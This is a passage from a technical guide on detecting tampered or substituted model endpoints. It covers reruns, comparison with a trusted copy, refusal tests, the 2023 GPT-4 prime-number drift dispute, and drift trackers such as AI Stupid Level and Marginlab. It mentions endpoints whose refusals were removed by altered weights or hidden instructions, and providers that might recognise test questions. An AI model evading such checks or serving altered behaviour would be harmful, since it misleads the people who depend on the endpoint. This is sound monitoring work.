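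1. Rerun the benchmark with fresh answers, spread over several hours. This removes chance and temporary congestion.
2. Fix the harness and the parameters, including the token limit, the reasoning effort and the dated version of the model. This removes the tester's own mistakes.
3. Run a trusted copy through the same harness in the same hour. This removes an outdated or unreproducible reference score.
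4. Compare the two sets of results question by question. This removes most of the noise caused by the difficulty of the questions, and it shows where the losses are.
5. Try a second provider of the same model. A normal score there removes faults that every provider shares, such as a bad template in the released files.
6. Read the failed answers. This removes empty replies, cut-off replies and correct answers that the harness marked wrong.
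7. Test refusals and tool calls. If only tool calls fail, the likely cause is a template or parser fault. If refusals have disappeared, altered weights or a hidden instruction become much more likely.
8. Ask the provider which version and configuration it runs. This removes authorised updates, added filters and disclosed compression.

The harness needs a version number because its maintainers keep changing it. The change log on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a bug fix and two new scaffolds on 13 February 2026, then new logic for giving tools to some OpenAI models on 6 March. Epoch AI didn't expect the March change to affect existing scores, but a tester who compares a January score with an April one still has to rule it out as the cause of any difference.

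Timing matters most when the reference is another hosted service. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The 6,930 answers showed no long-term trend, but the average score rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles that together spanned about 14 points out of 100. If the reference and the test are run at different points in these cycles, their scores could therefore differ by more than many model substitutions would cause.

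Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that heavy demand on the servers lowers the quality of the answers, though they couldn't observe the servers. They tested only one model on one problem, and picking the strongest cycles out of noisy data tends to exaggerate them. *AI in respiratory care*, a study that asked six chatbots the same questions every day for a week, found no significant change from day to day. But it used only 60 two-option questions per day, so it could reliably detect a difference between two days only if it was about 13 points or more.

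If the trusted copy runs on the tester's own hardware, the tester should repeat the comparison at different times of day, because that copy has no other customers and so no busy hours. A gap that appears only at busy hours suggests an overloaded server, or a provider that switches to a cheaper model when demand is high.

The second provider should run the model on its own servers. Two resellers that buy from the same supplier will share its faults, and their matching scores would make a serving fault look like a property of the model.

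The order of steps 1 to 6 suits an ordinary low score because the most common causes come first. The refusal test can come earlier because it takes as few as five prompts, and a tester with a specific reason to suspect an intruder should run it immediately.

In the invented example, suppose the first six steps explain nearly all the drops at sound endpoints and 90% of those at misconfigured ones, but none at the tampered one. That leaves 0.6 tampered endpoints, 1 misconfigured and 0.1 sound, so the chance of tampering is now about 35%. Suppose also that 70% of the remaining tampered endpoints have lost their refusals, compared with 1% of the others. An endpoint that fails the refusal test then has a 97% chance of having been tampered with, and one that passes has a 14% chance.

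### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023, a widely shared result seemed to show that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics within three months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions that OpenAI released in March and June. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It was right for 97.6% of them in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

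Many users already believed that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, and they took the paper as confirmation. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia said he and his colleagues weren't suggesting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They then tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all composite. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability.

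Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023, adding 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. The scores for each type of number can be calculated from their table of errors.

| GPT-4 version | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The 95-point drop shrank to 33 points, which is still large. The March version's 70.4% on composites may not reflect any real test for primality, because about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that looked only at the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would have scored close to the March version on both primes and composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with those endings, which probably explains most of the disagreement between this score and the claim that the March version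 was only guessing.

The revised paper also explains the drop better. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version usually gave only its answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. About three-quarters of the 33-point gap therefore depended on whether the model followed one instruction. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability.

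Programming scores had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that were "directly executable" fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had added text around the code, which the test harness tried to run as part of the program. A post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives one user's new scores. With the June replies fixed, the number of programs that passed rose from 5 to 35 out of 50, compared with 26 in March. The poster called this an improvement over March, but a difference of 9 programs could be chance, and the March replies had not been fixed in the same way.

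The prime-number questions worked as a test of identity, because they distinguished the March and June models, which OpenAI openly offered as separate dated versions. The mistake was to read the size of the deviation as a measure of lost ability. Scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately and reading a few dozen failures would have revealed this mistake quickly, but only if the test had included some composite numbers. A yes-or-no benchmark should have about as many questions with the answer "yes" as with the answer "no".

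### Public trackers in 2026

Several websites now test well-known models continuously, so a tester can check whether others saw a drop at the same time. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes one that covered 25 models on 8 November 2026. The site runs seven coding tasks seven times each every four hours, and tests reasoning and tool use daily.

The site looks for gradual declines with the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to ignore. Let xₜ be the median score on day t and x̄ₜ the average of the daily scores so far. The running total is

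mₜ = (x̄₁ − x₁ − δ) + … + (x̄ₜ − xₜ − δ),

where δ is a small tolerance. The site raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting decline keeps adding to the total.

For coding and reasoning, δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting 5-point drop adds at most 0.04 per day, so it takes at least eight days to trigger the alarm. A fault that affects only two daily medians must lower them by more than 16 points on average to trigger it. On 8 November, all 75 detectors were active and none had raised an alarm, which is consistent with stable models or with brief, moderate faults.

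A separate hourly test is meant to catch sudden failures. It uses two fixed prompts with two attempts each and compares scores from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the previous week. It raises an alarm only if the score falls by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. When the site simulated a fall from 100 to 50 in its past data, the test caught all 22 cases, with a median delay of four hours. Most substitutions would cause a much smaller fall.

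The 12-point minimum prevents many false alarms. With 25 models and one test per hour, the p-value rule alone would produce about six a day.

The site also takes the median of seven attempts at each coding task, according to AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift*. This protects the score from an occasional bad reply, but it also hides partial substitution. If one request in ten goes to a substitute that always fails a task the genuine model always passes, the median attempt fails only 0.3% of the time, while an average would fall by 10 points.

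AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) withholds the live tasks, the hidden tests and some calibration details. This makes it harder for a provider to recognise the questions, but it means outsiders can't fully check the results. The company also sells a router that uses these alarms to choose between models, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about drift.

Marginlab runs a narrower tracker for Claude Code. When it followed Opus 4.6, it ran 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the change needed for significance at the 5% level was 13.8 points for one day of testing (50 tasks), 4.8 for one week (350 tasks) and 2.3 for four weeks (1,400 tasks).

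Longer averages detect smaller lasting changes but dilute short ones. If the model's score drops by 10 points for two days, the weekly average falls by 2.9 points, which is below the weekly threshold. Each of the two daily results has less than a one-in-three chance of crossing the daily threshold.

Marginlab started the tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code. The tracker therefore measures what customers get, including faults in Claude Code itself like those Anthropic reported in spring 2026, so a drop in its scores is weak evidence that the weights changed.

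Academic studies run for shorter periods but publish more of their data. In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, published in PLOS One, Wiese (2026) gave three models the same 240 prompts every week for ten weeks. Human raters scored the 7,200 replies for correctness without knowing which model had written them. One model stayed stable, one improved steadily, and one got worse around week 6.

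Wiese couldn't tell why the third model declined. The study describes the models without naming them, so nobody else can compare the dates with a provider's change log. The model that improved was an open one on public endpoints, so comparing it with a trusted copy could have shown whether its weights had changed or its provider had fixed a fault. The statistical method required each stable period to last at least two weeks, so it couldn't have isolated a replacement that affected only one weekly test.

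### How often to test

A test can detect a temporary replacement only if it runs while the replacement is in place. If a replacement lasts D hours and begins at a random point between tests that are T hours apart, the chance that a test falls within it is D/T, up to 100%. D was 53.2 hours, calculated from the times Prime Intellect published.

| Time between tests | Chance that a test runs during the replacement | Chance that an unaffected capability score raises an alarm |
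|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% | 0.4% |
| 7 days | 32% | 1.6% |
| 3 days | 74% | 3.7% |
| 1 day | 100% (two or three tests) | 11% |

The last column assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and a replacement that doesn't change the benchmark score, so any alarms in that column would be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real intrusion. For a refusal test, which almost always detects a model that has lost its refusals, the middle column is close to the actual chance of detection.

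Refusal tests are small enough to run often. Fifteen prompts a day that the trusted copy reliably refuses add up to at least 30 during a 53-hour replacement, which is usually enough to catch an altered copy even if it handles only one request in ten. The earlier rule, which raises an alarm when the model refuses at most two of five prompts, would produce about 0.7 false alarms a year if applied hourly to a model that refuses 98% of such prompts.

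The rule for reacting to alarms also has to suit the length of the incident. *Model Fingerprinting*, a blog post on detecting model changes, recommends a warning after one day at three standard deviations from normal and contacting the provider after three such days in a row. This works for a slow decline in quality, but with daily tests, a replacement lasting 53 hours would usually end before the third test. If several prompts that the model always refused suddenly get full answers, the tester should repeat them at once and contact the provider the same day.

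Tests at random times are better than tests at a fixed hour because they are harder for a provider to recognise and can't keep missing a problem that occurs only at night.

### What to put in a report of suspected tampering

A report has to let the provider repeat the test and let others judge the result. Wiese recommends that every evaluation record the exact model name the API returned, the time of each call in UTC, the full sampling parameters and any known drift during the study. A report of suspected tampering needs these and more:

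- the provider, endpoint and route, including any router and its fallback settings, with the provider's request numbers if it returns them;
- the harness version, complete prompts, token limit, reasoning effort and grading method;
- the source of the reference, with the hash of the trusted weights and the hardware and software that ran them;
- the number of answers from each side, both scores with their uncertainty, the number of questions on which only one side was right, and the number of missing replies;
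- how many other endpoints and benchmarks the tester tried, because one alarm in forty tests means much less than one alarm in one;
- the raw replies from both sides;
- each innocent explanation the tester checked, the result, and the explanations that remain.

The report's main claim should cover only what the tests showed, such as "This endpoint refused 1 of 30 requests that the published weights refused every time." The provider can check that claim. Saying that the provider was hacked would be a guess about the cause, because a hidden system prompt could have produced the same result.

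The report should go first to the provider's security contact, and also to the router if the requests went through one. Prime Intellect, for example, publishes an address for findings and a policy with response times and legal protection for people who report problems. The tester should ask for the hash of the weights in use, the release date, numerical precision, serving software, chat template, system prompt, filters, and the times of any recent changes. Withholding some of the test prompts also helps, because the tester can then check any announced repair with prompts the provider hasn't seen.
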